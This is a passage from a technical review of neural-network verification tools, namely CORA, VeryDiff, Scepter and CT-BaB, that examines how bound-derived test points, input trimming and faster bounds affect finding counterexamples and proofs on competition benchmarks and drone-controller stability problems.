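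The published formula has sign(a·g) without the minus sign, so it gives the point furthest from the unsafe set. In the example, a is (−1, 0) and b is −3/2. The published formula gives the input (−0.707, 0.707), where y₁ is 0, its lowest value in the box.

The error is probably only in the notation. The toolbox's documentation (Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, *Manual v2026*) uses inequalities of the form Ay + b ≤ 0 to describe the allowed outputs, not the unsafe ones. With that meaning, a violation has to raise Ay, so the printed sign is correct. CORA also seems unlikely to have found hundreds of violations by testing the corner that looks safest.

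### How good the test point is

The test point is only as good as the linear approximation behind it. For a property with a single linear condition, the zonotope describes the margin m(x) as a linear function ℓ(x) plus an error of at most E in either direction, where E adds up the effects of all the error factors. The test point x̃ minimises ℓ exactly. If the true margin is lowest at x*, then

m(x̃) ≤ ℓ(x̃) + E ≤ ℓ(x*) + E ≤ m(x*) + 2E.

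The margin at the test point is therefore at most 2E above the lowest margin in the region. If any input in the region has a margin below −2E, the test point is a counterexample.

E shrinks with the region. The error generator of an undecided neuron has length at most one eighth of the width of the neuron's range, and it vanishes once the neuron is on or off throughout the region. When no neuron is undecided, the network is linear on the region, E is zero, and the test point is exactly the worst input. Testing the midpoint of such a region can still miss a violation in a corner, because the midpoint's margin is halfway between the lowest and highest margins in the region.

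A one-step gradient attack from the centre of the box also ends at a corner if each input moves by half its range. Where the network is linear over the whole region, both methods choose the same corner. They can differ when a neuron switches inside the region, because the gradient at the centre includes only neurons that are on there. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and the output ReLU(4x − 1) − x, and outputs of 1.5 or more are unsafe. At x = 0 the neuron is off and the slope is −1, so the gradient attack moves to x = −1, where the output is 1. The neuron's range is [−5, 3], so CORA gives it a slope of 3/8. The slope of the whole approximation is then 4 × 3/8 − 1 = 0.5, so the test point is x = 1, where the output is 2, which is unsafe.

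Testing corners is a drawback when the violation lies inside the region. In the earlier one-input network, violations lie between 0.63 and 0.67, and midpoint tests found one on the fifth test, after seven bounds. With the same halving and left-first order, CORA's rule needs six tests and eight bounds. On the first three undecided pieces, the slopes of the three neurons cancel, so the rule selects neither end and tests the midpoint. On the next two, it tests the left end, 0.625, which was already tested. The rule selects the right end, which is a counterexample, only once the piece has shrunk to [0.625, 0.65625].

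Properties with several conditions cause a different problem, because CORA computes one test point for each condition, and each point may fail the other conditions. Suppose that an output in the two-input example is unsafe only if y₁ is at least 3/2 and y₂ is at least 1/4. CORA's first test point is (0.707, −0.707), with output (2, 0), and its second is (0.707, 0.707), with output (1, 1). Neither output meets both conditions, although the outputs for about 1.6% of the box do. ACAS Xu's property 2 has this form, because an output is unsafe only if the score for "clear of conflict" is higher than each of the other four.

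Once CORA has the output zonotope, it needs only the signs of a few products and one run of the network to choose and test a point. Computing the bound takes much more work, because CORA has to pass every generator through the network. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, so a bound can take up to about 300 times as much arithmetic as a test. By the earlier break-even calculation, such bounds are worthwhile only when violations are rare or the user needs a proof anyway.

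### Trimming away safe inputs

Ordinary branch and bound discards a subregion only if it can certify all of it. CORA can also remove part of a subregion that it cannot certify. It calculates a condition that every violating input must meet, then shrinks the subregion to a smaller box that still contains every input in it meeting that condition.

The derivation starts from an unsafe output, Ay ≤ b. Let G be the matrix of output generators that belong to the input factors β, and let H be the matrix of those that belong to the error factors η. Then y = c + Gβ + Hη, and substituting this into the inequality gives

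AGβ ≤ b − Ac − AHη.

The error factors are unknown, but each lies between −1 and 1, so −AHη is at most |AH|1, where |AH|1 adds up the absolute values in each row. Every violating input therefore satisfies

AGβ ≤ b − Ac + |AH|1.

Any input that breaks this condition is safe, and CORA can discard it.

For the two-input example with the single condition y₁ ≥ 3/2, the formula gives −β₁/2 + β₂/2 ≤ −1/2, or β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. Because β₂ ≥ −1 and β₁ ≤ 1, this requires β₁ ≥ 0 and β₂ ≤ 0, which removes three quarters of the box without splitting it. Violations make up an eighth of the original box and half of what remains, so random sampling would need an average of two tests instead of eight to find one.

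Unlike FFN's shrinking, CORA's trimming cannot cut off a violation, because it removes only inputs that the bounds prove safe. Trimming also tightens the next bound, since the smaller box leaves fewer neurons undecided. That bound gives a new condition, which may allow another trim. In the experiments, CORA trimmed each new subregion eight times before putting it in the queue.

With a single condition, the test point is the corner of the box that satisfies the condition by the widest margin, so trimming cuts only from the other sides and never removes it. If the real network is safe at that corner, CORA may test the same corner again in the smaller box. The search makes progress only when tighter bounds change the sign of a slope or a split puts the violation in a part with different corners.

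CORA stores the trimmed region as a box, so it loses the slanted edge of the condition. With two conditions, this can leave the box larger than necessary. In the two-condition example, a second round of bounds gives β₁ + β₂ ≥ 0 in addition to β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1. Adding these shows that β₁ is at least 0.5, but CORA applies each condition separately and leaves the lower limit at 0. Linear programs would find the tighter limit. Koller and colleagues tried them on 45 ACAS Xu problems in which the property holds. The average number of subproblems fell only from 277.6 to 277.0, while the average time rose from 1 second to 823 seconds.

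The verifier α,β-CROWN now uses a similar technique. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions from α,β-CROWN's linear bounds instead of from zonotopes. The paper proves that a short formula gives the smallest box containing every input that satisfies a single condition, and it applies the formula to each condition when there are several. A second version keeps the condition's slanted edge and uses it to tighten each neuron's range directly. This normally requires solving a linear program, but with a box and one condition it reduces to maximizing a function of one variable, which takes little more than sorting a list. On a graphics processor, this was about 880 times as fast as a commercial solver that stopped after ten steps. On some benchmarks, the two versions reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%.

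### What trimming added

Koller and colleagues ran CORA with and without trimming on eight benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition. A benchmark is a collection of instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *VNN-COMP 2024 Report*). One of the benchmarks, a set of image classifiers, is also called cora. The averages in the table cover only the instances that both versions solved.

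| Benchmark | Violations found, without → with trimming | Average subproblems | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 47 → 47 | 1,611 → 652 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| safenlp (sentence classifiers) | 575 → 652 | 4,402 → 1,529 | 1.6 → 0.3 |
| cora (image classifiers) | 54 → 128 | 3.5 → 1 | 4.9 → 0.1 |
| metaroom (image classifiers) | 3 → 7 | 18.8 → 18.5 | 7.6 → 1.1 |
| collins-rul-cnn (maintenance) | 32 → 32 | 3.5 → 1.5 | 8.6 → 0.1 |
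| dist-shift (detecting unusual data) | 8 → 8 | 65 → 6 | 0.6 → 0.2 |
| linearizenn (aircraft taxiing) | 1 → 1 | 38 → 32 | 0.4 → 0.7 |
| tllverifybench (lattice networks) | 17 → 17 | 118 → 111 | 18.7 → 36.1 |

Across the eight benchmarks, trimming added 155 violations but only 13 proofs, all on safenlp. In these experiments it mainly helped find counterexamples, although Koller and colleagues present it mainly as a way to reduce the number of subproblems. This is likely because every trim leads to a new bound, and a tighter bound gives a better test point.

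The extra violations did not necessarily come from splitting. On the cora benchmark, CORA with trimming did not split the region for any instance that both versions solved, including the 54 with violations. Without trimming, it needed up to nine subproblems to find those violations. VeriNet's gradient searches showed the same pattern on digit classifiers.

On ACAS Xu, trimming could not have increased the number of violations found, because CORA already had all 47 without it. α,β-CROWN found the same number in the 2024 competition, where it solved all 186 instances. Trimming did reduce the number of subproblems on the hardest instance from 133,438 to 36,134, and it cut the longest running time from 32.5 seconds to 15.1. But it raised the maximum time for one round of the search from 119 to 303 milliseconds, and the average instance took slightly longer. The two other benchmarks that slowed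 down, linearizenn and tllverifybench, also have few inputs (four and two). On such benchmarks, plain splitting is often fast enough that the extra calculation is not worth it.

The subproblem counts cover both proofs and counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, 138 of the 185 solved instances are proofs, so the drop from 1,611 to 652 subproblems is weak evidence of how soon CORA finds a violation.

### The test points against a gradient attack

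To measure the effect of the test points alone, Koller and colleagues replaced them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on safenlp and stopped both versions after 50 iterations. CORA's own points found violations in 647 of the 1,080 instances, and FGSM found them in 257. They describe this as 60.3% more, but that figure is the difference divided by 647 instead of by 257. The correct increase is about 152%.

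α,β-CROWN found violations in 659 of the safenlp instances, so at least that many have one. CORA's points found 98% of these known violations within 50 iterations, and FGSM found 39%.

FGSM is a weak baseline, because the gradient attacks in verifiers usually take many steps and restart several times, which takes little compute on a small network. The limit of 50 iterations also does not account for running time. That is reasonable for comparing two kinds of test point, but it does not show what a longer gradient search could have found while CORA was computing its bounds. The experiment shows that, inside branch and bound, a point computed from the bounds is much better than one gradient step.

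A comparison with midpoints would be just as useful, since ReluVal and DCut use them. According to Althoff and colleagues, CORA users can choose between the centre of the region, FGSM and the bound-derived point, so the comparison would only require changing a setting. Koller and colleagues report results only for FGSM and the bound-derived point. They also do not report how many of the 647 violations CORA found in the first iteration, before it split the region.

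### The comparison with the 2024 competition

Koller and colleagues also compared CORA with the top five tools from the 2024 competition. These were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, PyRAT (which combines several kinds of bound) and Marabou (a successor to Reluplex). The table shows how many violations each tool found.

| Benchmark | CORA | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
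| ACAS Xu | 47 | 47 | 46 | 47 | 45 | 46 |
| safenlp | 652 | 659 | 650 | 586 | 375 | 642 |
| cora | 128 | 134 | 134 | 128 | 134 | 6 |
| metaroom | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| collins-rul-cnn | 32 | 32 | 32 | 28 | 32 | 32 |
| Other three | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 25 | 16 |
| Total | 892 | 905 | 895 | 821 | 618 | 744 |

(nnenum has no result for dist-shift, one of the other three.)

CORA found as many violations as the best tool on six of the eight benchmarks. It found seven fewer than α,β-CROWN on safenlp and six fewer on cora. The gap in proofs on safenlp is much wider, at 311 to 421, so CORA is closer to the best tool at finding violations than at proving that none exist.

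CORA's results come from a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the competition's come from servers with 24. But CORA's developers could already see the other tools' results, which the 2024 entrants could not. Neither difference is likely to explain much on safenlp, where CORA took at most 12.4 seconds on each instance it solved both with and without trimming.

The graphics processor made a larger difference. CORA uses only matrix operations, so it can bound and test many subregions at once. Without the graphics processor, working through one subregion at a time, it solved 83.1% of the safenlp instances. With it, in batches of 1,024, CORA solved 89.2%. Among the instances that every configuration solved, the longest run fell from 14.7 seconds to 1.5 seconds.

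The totals also depend heavily on safenlp, which accounts for 73% of α,β-CROWN's violations and which Ladner and colleagues still list among the benchmarks for 2026. The totals combine violations that a tool found with an opening attack and those it found while splitting. α,β-CROWN's lead of 13 and CORA's strong result therefore do not show that α,β-CROWN's bounds or splits are better for finding counterexamples, or that another tool would benefit from adopting CORA's test points.

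## VeryDiff: looking for inputs on which two networks disagree

VeryDiff checks whether two networks behave alike, for example an original network and a smaller copy of it. Like CORA, it halves the input region and tests points computed from its bounds. On networks with five inputs, it found slightly more disagreements than any other tool compared. On image classifiers, it found just over half as many as α,β-CROWN, although it completed twice as many proofs. Tight bounds alone therefore do not make a tool good at finding counterexamples, though VeryDiff found fewer on the same classifiers without them.

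### Two definitions of equivalence

Engineers often prune a trained network, removing weights or whole neurons that seem to matter little. The smaller network runs faster, but its outputs are no longer exactly the same as the original's. An equivalence property limits how far two networks f₁ and f₂ may differ on an input region.

- **ε-equivalence** requires that f₁(x) and f₂(x) differ by less than ε for every x in the region. VeryDiff applies this limit to each output separately.
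- **Top-1 equivalence** requires that both networks give the highest score to the same class for every x in the region.

Neither property implies the other. If one network gives two classes the scores 1.00 and 0.98 and the other gives them 0.98 and 1.00, the outputs differ by only 0.02 but the classifications differ. If the scores are 5 and 1 in one network and 50 and 1 in the other, the classifications agree but one output differs by 45.

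An ordinary verifier can check either property by joining the two networks into one. But its bounds are often loose, because approximation errors build up separately in each half and do not cancel when the verifier compares the outputs.

### How VeryDiff bounds the difference

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, pass three zonotopes through the layers together. Two enclose the values in the two networks, and the third encloses the difference between them. If the values entering a layer are v₁ and v₂, the difference after the weights and offsets is

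W₁(v₁ − v₂) + (W₁ − W₂)v₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

All three terms tend to stay small when the networks have similar weights and offsets. Each pair of ReLUs then falls into one of nine cases, depending on whether each neuron is on, off or undecided. VeryDiff adds a new error term to the difference in the three cases where at least one neuron is undecided and neither is off.

For example, let f₁(x) = ReLU(x) and f₂(x) = ReLU(0.9x), with x between −1 and 1. The true difference lies between 0 and 0.1. Subtracting the two networks' zonotopes gives a bound of [−0.5, 0.55], because each ReLU adds its own error. VeryDiff starts from the difference before the ReLUs, 0.1x, and gets [−0.1, 0.1]. If ε is 0.2, this bound proves equivalence without the split that the looser bound would require.

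If the bounds are inconclusive, VeryDiff halves one input's range. To choose which input, it multiplies each range by an estimate of how strongly that input affects the bounds, both directly and through undecided neurons. The estimate is for each network's outputs, not the difference between them, so the rule does not specifically target disagreements.

In each subregion, VeryDiff tests the centre and the inputs where the violation is largest according to the zonotope. In the example, the zonotope for the difference rises with x, so VeryDiff tests x = 1 as well as the centre, x = 0. If ε were 0.08, the centre would show no difference, but x = 1 would be a counterexample.

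This kind of test point suits ε-equivalence, because a difference of ε or more in one output is enough to violate it. CORA's test points can fail when a violation must meet several conditions at once. Top-1 equivalence is such a case, since one class must have the highest output in f₁ and another must have a higher output than that class in f₂. For this property, VeryDiff solves a linear program for each pair of classes and runs the real networks on the solution.

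### Five inputs and 784 inputs

An earlier version of the paper, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), describes the experiments in its appendices. In the aircraft problems, the second network was an ACAS Xu network with 5% to 30% of its neurons removed, and ε was 0.05. In the digit problems, it was an MNIST classifier with 5% of its neurons removed, and ε was 1. Each tool had two minutes per problem on one processor thread.

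VeryDiff's rivals included two other tools built for equivalence. NNEquiv splits on neurons, and MILPEquiv passes both networks to a general-purpose optimiser.

| Tool | Aircraft: proofs | Aircraft: counterexamples | Digits: proofs | Digits: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
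| MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | not run in full | not run in full |

VeryDiff found slightly more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN on the 306 aircraft problems, 153 compared with 150. At most 156 of the problems can have a counterexample, because VeryDiff proved the other 150. VeryDiff was typically about 15 times as fast on the problems that both tools solved, but that figure combines proofs with counterexamples.

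VeryDiff fell behind on the digit problems. It proved 352 of 701 properties, so at most 349 have a counterexample, and it found counterexamples for only 62. Halving inputs works poorly when there are hundreds of them, as the earlier arithmetic showed. In some regions all 784 pixels can change slightly, but in others only 15 to 24 chosen pixels can change. The published totals combine both kinds of region, so they do not show on which kind VeryDiff fell behind.

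The totals also leave out the easiest violations. Teuber and colleagues dropped every problem in which the centre of the full region already violates the property, which one run of each network is enough to show. This removed 1,699 of the 2,400 problems in the original digit set (100 images, eight region sizes and three networks), or 71%, including every problem for the two larger networks. If α,β-CROWN would also have solved them all, keeping them would have changed the score from 62 against 110 to 1,761 against 1,809, and the relative gap would have almost disappeared.

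### Why the rivals found more

Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples because of its attacks. This is plausible because Charon's gradient searches also did much better on images than ReluVal's midpoint tests. α,β-CROWN spent up to 80% of its time on the digit problems tightening the ranges of neurons, so it may have found many of its counterexamples in a short search at the start.

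Teuber and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did not run α,β-CROWN without its attacks or count the counterexamples it found before splitting. They also don't specify which attack they mean. The earlier version refers to the tool's "early phases", but the work that both versions cite describes attacks that use branch and bound.

NNEquiv found 103 counterexamples on the digit problems, two thirds more than VeryDiff, although its published method has no gradient attack. This suggests that gradient attacks are not the whole explanation. NNEquiv also proved none of the properties, so its bounds cannot explain why it found so many counterexamples.

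*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) extends nnenum's method to two networks. Their tool, NNEquiv, splits the set of inputs at undecided neurons in the first network, then splits each piece the same way in the second. Once no neuron in either network is undecided, both networks are linear on the piece, and a linear program can find the input where they differ most. VeryDiff may need to halve a region many times to isolate such a piece, because its cuts do not follow the boundaries where neurons switch.

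Splitting on neurons does not guarantee success either. Marabou splits this way but found only 24 counterexamples on the digit problems. It also returned 13 false counterexamples to properties that the other tools had proved. The tools differ in their bounds, splits, test points and attacks, so comparing their totals cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of the same network on slightly different inputs. Its tool, SABRE, splits on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs, considering separately the cases where the value is higher in the first run and where it is higher in the second. SABRE solved more problems, in less time, than methods that split on whether individual neurons are on or off. A pruned network and its original also have matching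 neurons, so the method might work for them too, but the experiments did not include such pairs.

### What tighter bounds added

Teuber and colleagues got clearer evidence about the effect of bounds by running VeryDiff with its difference zonotope and again with the looser bound from subtracting the two networks' zonotopes. The table shows the number of counterexamples each version found, with the number of proofs in brackets.

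| Problems | Property | With difference zonotope | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | ε-equivalence | 153 (150) | 152 (149) |
| Digits, pruned | ε-equivalence | 62 (352) | 21 (23) |
| Digits, pruned and retrained | ε-equivalence | 310 (484) | 154 (106) |
| Digits, pruned | top-1 equivalence | 53 (885) | 74 (895) |
| Digits, pruned and retrained | top-1 equivalence | 131 (1,401) | 152 (1,433) |

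(For ε-equivalence on the pruned digit networks, the original table gives 1,761 and 1,720 counterexamples. These totals appear to include the 1,699 problems with a violation at the centre, so the table above leaves those out.)

For ε-equivalence on the digit networks, tighter bounds at least doubled the number of counterexamples VeryDiff found. Tighter bounds let it discard more of the region, and a more accurate zonotope can also give better test points. Bounds can therefore help find counterexamples, even though VeryDiff scored low against α,β-CROWN, whose other methods more than made up for its weaker bounds.

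For top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff found fewer counterexamples with the difference zonotope. Knowing that two scores changed only slightly between the networks rarely determines which class wins, because the winner in f₁ may be barely ahead. Calculating the difference zonotope also takes time that VeryDiff could have spent on more subregions.

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a third property, which requires the two networks to agree only where f₁ is confident. Confidence is the probability that f₁ assigns to its chosen class. To check a confidence threshold δ, VeryDiff requires the highest score to exceed each of the others by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). Every input with confidence of at least δ meets this condition, but so do some inputs with lower confidence. With five classes and a threshold of 90%, inputs with a confidence as low as 69% can pass, so a disagreement may be a false alarm.

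VeryDiff found real counterexamples to this property in 1,427 of 1,600 problems on classifiers for particle collisions. In 52 of these, its first candidate was a false alarm and further search found a real counterexample. The high total is weak evidence of a powerful search, because pruning had badly damaged many of the networks, and such networks disagree with the originals on many inputs. Removing 30% of one network's neurons reduced its accuracy from 75% to 46%, even with some retraining.

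### The comparison with NeuroDiff

*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also bounds the difference between two networks, but with symbolic intervals instead of zonotopes. Its program checks only one output, usually the score of the predicted class, so Teuber and colleagues gave VeryDiff the same narrower task in a separate comparison of the two tools.

VeryDiff found more counterexamples than NeuroDiff, with 161 against 79 on the aircraft networks and 242 against 48 on the digit networks. It also proved more properties, with 169 against 121 on the aircraft networks and 457 against 410 on the digit networks. On the digit networks, VeryDiff found five times as many counterexamples but proved only 11% more properties. The choice of test points probably explains part of the large difference in counterexamples, but no experiment compared the two tools on the same points.

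### Regions centred on known disagreements

The 2021 paper on NNEquiv reports a much stronger result. NNEquiv found counterexamples in 890 of 900 problems, while the better of two versions of MILPEquiv found them in 315. NNEquiv averaged 2.7 seconds per counterexample, and that version of MILPEquiv averaged 7.2.

To create the problems, Teuber and colleagues drew random inputs until they had 100 that violated equivalence for each of nine pairs of networks. They centred a region on each of these inputs and gave the tools two minutes to find a counterexample there. Running both networks once at the centre of each region would have solved all 900 problems. NNEquiv missed ten of them, so it evidently did not test the centres.

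The advantage of this design is that every region is known to contain a violation, so a tool that finds nothing has missed one. In the later digit experiment, by contrast, VeryDiff left 287 problems undecided, and some of those may have no counterexample.

The experiment can therefore compare how quickly two proof methods find a violation when neither tests the centre. NNEquiv was faster, which Teuber and colleagues attribute to the time MILPEquiv needs to find any valid solution, because its optimiser must first determine which neurons are on and off. The experiment cannot show that either method finds counterexamples sooner than ordinary testing, which had already found all 900.

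Choosing violations by random sampling also favours easy problems. If violations fill 10% of one half of the input space and 0.1% of the other, random sampling would find 100 times as many in the first half, so about 99% of the chosen regions would be centred there. Moving each region so that the known violation lies at a random position inside it would stop the centre test from succeeding automatically, but most of the violations would still be easy to hit.

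In the later experiment, which excluded violations at the centre, NNEquiv still found more counterexamples than MILPEquiv on the aircraft problems (142 versus three).

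## Stability checks for a drone controller: millions of subregions a second

Unlike the comparisons so far, an experiment in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) keeps the search the same and only computes the bounds faster, so that it can process more subregions in the same time. It uses a system called Scepter, which processed about five times as many subregions per second on a drone-stability benchmark as the library it was compared with. Across two benchmarks, the speedup added 69 proofs and no counterexamples, probably because the search had already found every violation with the slower library.

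### What a Lyapunov function proves

A controller reads a machine's state, such as a drone's position and speed, and sets the motors accordingly. Engineers want to know from which starting states the drone will settle into a steady hover. They cannot simulate a flight from every starting state, and each flight may take many steps.

A Lyapunov function V makes it unnecessary to follow whole flights. It gives each state a number that behaves like energy, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use the following property. For every state x in a box B with V(x) < ρ, the next state x′ must also lie in B and satisfy

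V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where the positive constant κ sets how fast V has to fall. If the property holds, every flight that starts where V is below ρ converges to the target. That set of starting states is the region of attraction. The verifier checks only one step from each state, because the next state is again in the region and the same guarantee applies to it.

A machine with a single state variable shows where violations tend to lie. Let x be its signed distance from the target, and let V = |x|. Without a motor, each step multiplies x by 1.2. The motor reduces the distance by 0.4|x|, up to a maximum of 0.18. The distance therefore shrinks only while |x| is below 0.9, the point where the growth per step reaches 0.18. Suppose a designer claims a region of attraction with ρ = 0.92 and requires only that V decrease at each step. The violations are then the points where |x| is between 0.9 and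 0.92, just inside the edge of the claimed region. They fill 2% of the box from −1 to 1, so random sampling needs 50 tests on average to find one.

A gradient attack has trouble finding such a violation. Shi and colleagues score a state x by the smaller of ρ − V(x) and the amount by which the step breaks the requirement, which is zero if the step meets it. The score is zero over 90% of the box, so the gradient gives no direction there, as in the flat parts of the earlier one-input network. From x = 0.97, outside the claimed region, the gradient leads inwards to the violation, but an attack step longer than 0.02 can jump over it.

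With more inputs, the region of attraction can be a tiny part of the box. For a drone with six state variables, the largest region that Shi and colleagues verified has a volume of 54.39, in a box of about 5,430, so only 1% of random tests would land in it. For a version with eight variables, the region that an earlier method achieved fills about one part in 150,000 of the box. Violations of the property can occur only inside the claimed region, so they would fill an even smaller share of the box.

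### The lsnc_relu benchmark

The lsnc_relu benchmark has 80 properties of one small network. The network's six inputs are the two position coordinates and the tilt of a drone moving in a vertical plane, and the rates at which these three values change. Ladner and colleagues list 275 parameters for the network, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network.

The network combines the controller, the Lyapunov function and a model of the drone's motion. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes an earlier version that used the nonlinear equations of motion and had 20 random subregions for each of two models. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that lsnc_relu replaces those equations with a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate them. Verifiers then don't have to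 handle trigonometric functions, but a proof applies only to the approximation, not the original equations.

Each property covers a random ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Setting c₁ above zero excludes the target state. V and the required decrease are both zero there, so even slightly loose bounds would fail to prove the property. The ring is not a box, but the verifier still splits a box of states and can discard any piece it proves is outside the ring.

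The network's developers trained it with Shi and colleagues' method, which searches for violations and trains the network to remove them. Any remaining violations are therefore probably hard to find. There may also be very few, since Scepter proved at least 68 of the 80 properties.

### More subregions in the same time

Scepter computes DeepPoly bounds by carrying linear formulas back through the network. Ordinary programs work out which coefficients can be nonzero and how to store them on every call. The answers depend on the network's layout, which stays the same when the verifier splits the input region, so Scepter works them out once for each network and reuses the resulting program for every subregion. This keeps the graphics processor busy, whereas ordinary programs often leave it waiting for the next instruction. In a separate test on 41 networks, Scepter reduced idle time by a factor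 of 14 compared with auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the bounds in α,β-CROWN.

Singh and colleagues then ran Scepter and auto_LiRPA in the same splitting procedure with the same search settings. They allowed 25 seconds per property on lsnc_relu and 100 seconds on Cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for nine control tasks.

| Result | Scepter | auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|
| lsnc_relu: solved, out of 80 | 80 | 12 |
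| Cersyve: counterexamples | 18 | 18 |
| Cersyve: proofs | 15 | 14 |
| Cersyve: out of time | 3 | 4 |

On lsnc_relu, Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million subregions a second, and its throughput was 5.42 times that of auto_LiRPA on average. It solved every property within 19 seconds. At the median rate, it would process at most about 120 million subregions in that time, while auto_LiRPA would process about 29 million before reaching its time limit.

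In six dimensions, having that many more subregions makes each one only slightly smaller. Cutting every input range into 18 equal parts gives about 34 million subregions, and cutting it into 22 gives about 113 million. The 68 extra proofs therefore needed only slightly finer splitting than auto_LiRPA could do in 25 seconds, and it would probably have completed them too with a two-minute limit.

### Why the extra speed found no more counterexamples

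Singh and colleagues do not say how many of the 12 lsnc_relu properties that both versions solved were violated. Both versions found the same number of violations, because all 68 of Scepter's additional results are proofs. Scepter also settled every property, so there were no further violations to find.

Cersyve probably had none either. Its certificates define a set of safe states, much as a Lyapunov function does. One property requires every state in the set to respect the safety limits, and the other requires that no step leads out of the set. Each of the nine tasks has a pre-trained network and a fine-tuned one, giving 36 network-property pairs.

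In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), who created the benchmark, verified a network for each of the nine tasks. If these are the fine-tuned networks in the benchmark, the 18 pairs that include them have no counterexamples, so the 18 counterexamples must come from the 18 pairs with pre-trained networks, one from each. In that case, neither version missed a violation, and the properties in the three pairs that Scepter left undecided hold.

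The violations in the pre-trained networks are probably easy to find, since Yang and colleagues say that such networks usually have many of them. A benchmark with violations that are harder to find might show a benefit from faster bounds that this one cannot.

With faster bounds, the verifier could still find the same violations sooner. Scepter was 3.37 times as fast on the 32 Cersyve pairs that both versions solved, but this average combines 18 counterexamples with 14 proofs. If the counterexamples were found no sooner, the proofs must have been 16 times as fast on average. That is possible, because Scepter is more than 20 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on some small image classifiers. If the proofs sped up about as much as the solved lsnc_relu properties, which were 5.94 times as fast, the counterexamples were found roughly twice as fast.

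Singh and colleagues do not say which points the procedure tested, whether it found the violations before or after the first split, or how long each one took. The number of subregions checked per second matters only if the procedure found the violations after the first split, in which case a faster version would reach the same subregions sooner. The 18 counterexamples are therefore not evidence that testing inside subregions works better than testing the whole region.

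The experiment also did not include a run that only tested points. By the earlier estimate of how much computation a bound needs, bounding 6.27 million subregions a second takes roughly as much computation as testing 38 million points a second on a network with six inputs. At that rate, random sampling could test about 940 million points in 25 seconds, which would give it a 95% chance of hitting any violation that fills more than about three billionths of the box. To justify computing bounds to find violations, a verifier would have to find rarer ones than that or find them in less time.

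### Counterexamples as training data

Controller designers also use counterexamples for training. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) trains a controller and its Lyapunov function, searches for states that violate the property being verified, adds them to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when a verifier proves that no counterexamples remain.

Early in training, a verifier is an inefficient source of counterexamples because each run stops at the first one. Yang and colleagues therefore search for counterexamples by gradient from many states at once, and start the verifier only when this search finds hardly any. By then, the remaining violations can be extremely sparse, especially when there are many state variables. Discarding certified pieces should help most at this stage.

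Yang and colleagues use a gradient search to look for states in the safe set from which the system would leave the set in one time step. These states must lie near the set's boundary, where an ordinary search has to take tiny steps to stay inside the set. Yang and colleagues turn the search direction towards the boundary's tangent, so that the search can take longer steps along the boundary.

Training on counterexamples can remove them without improving the controller. In the weak-motor example, lowering ρ from 0.92 to 0.9 removes every violation only by shrinking the safe set. Yang and colleagues found that the set sometimes shrank until it disappeared. To counter this, they reward the network for including states that respect the safety limits and enter the set in one step.

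A CEGIS loop also produces many similar verification problems. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* takes 680 of them from the training of a Lyapunov function for a spacecraft docking system with four state variables. The loop retrains the Lyapunov function but keeps the controller fixed. The verifier tries each problem for 5 seconds. If it has no answer by then, it splits the input region in half and tries again, with a longer time limit for each new attempt.

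The method saves work by storing conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that the verifier has shown cannot occur at any violation in the region. When the region is split in half, the same combinations are ruled out in both halves, so the verifier can skip them. This reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds and raised the number of solved problems from 489 to 491.

These figures leave out 189 problems that the verifier solved without splitting, because remembered conflicts could not help there. Even if each had taken the full 5 seconds, including them would lower the speedup only from 1.92-fold to about 1.88-fold. The omission matters more for finding counterexamples, because the published results do not separate violations from proofs in either group. The verifier may have found most of the counterexamples before splitting, or very few.

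### Gradient search in a changing set of subregions

Shi and colleagues' training method, CT-BaB, uses gradient search to look for violations in every subregion of the box and computes an upper bound on the violation there. It then trains the controller and the Lyapunov function to reduce both the worst violation found and the worst bound. Training on the violations found removes most counterexamples quickly, and lowering the bounds makes the result easier to prove.

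After each pass through the data, CT-BaB halves every subregion that it could not certify. It tries a cut along each input and keeps the one that gives the two halves the lowest total training loss. Unlike an ordinary verifier, it cannot discard certified subregions, because the next change to the network may introduce a violation there. For the drone with six state variables, the set grew from 46,336 subregions to 29 million in an hour and a half of training. CT-BaB had certified 95.6% of them by the end, and α,β-CROWN proved the rest by splitting them further.

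Shi and colleagues compared the result with an earlier CEGIS method, which searches for counterexamples over the whole box.

| Drone model | Method | Verification time | Volume of the region of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six variables | CEGIS | 1.1 hours | 3.29 |
| Six variables | CT-BaB | 49 seconds | 54.39 |
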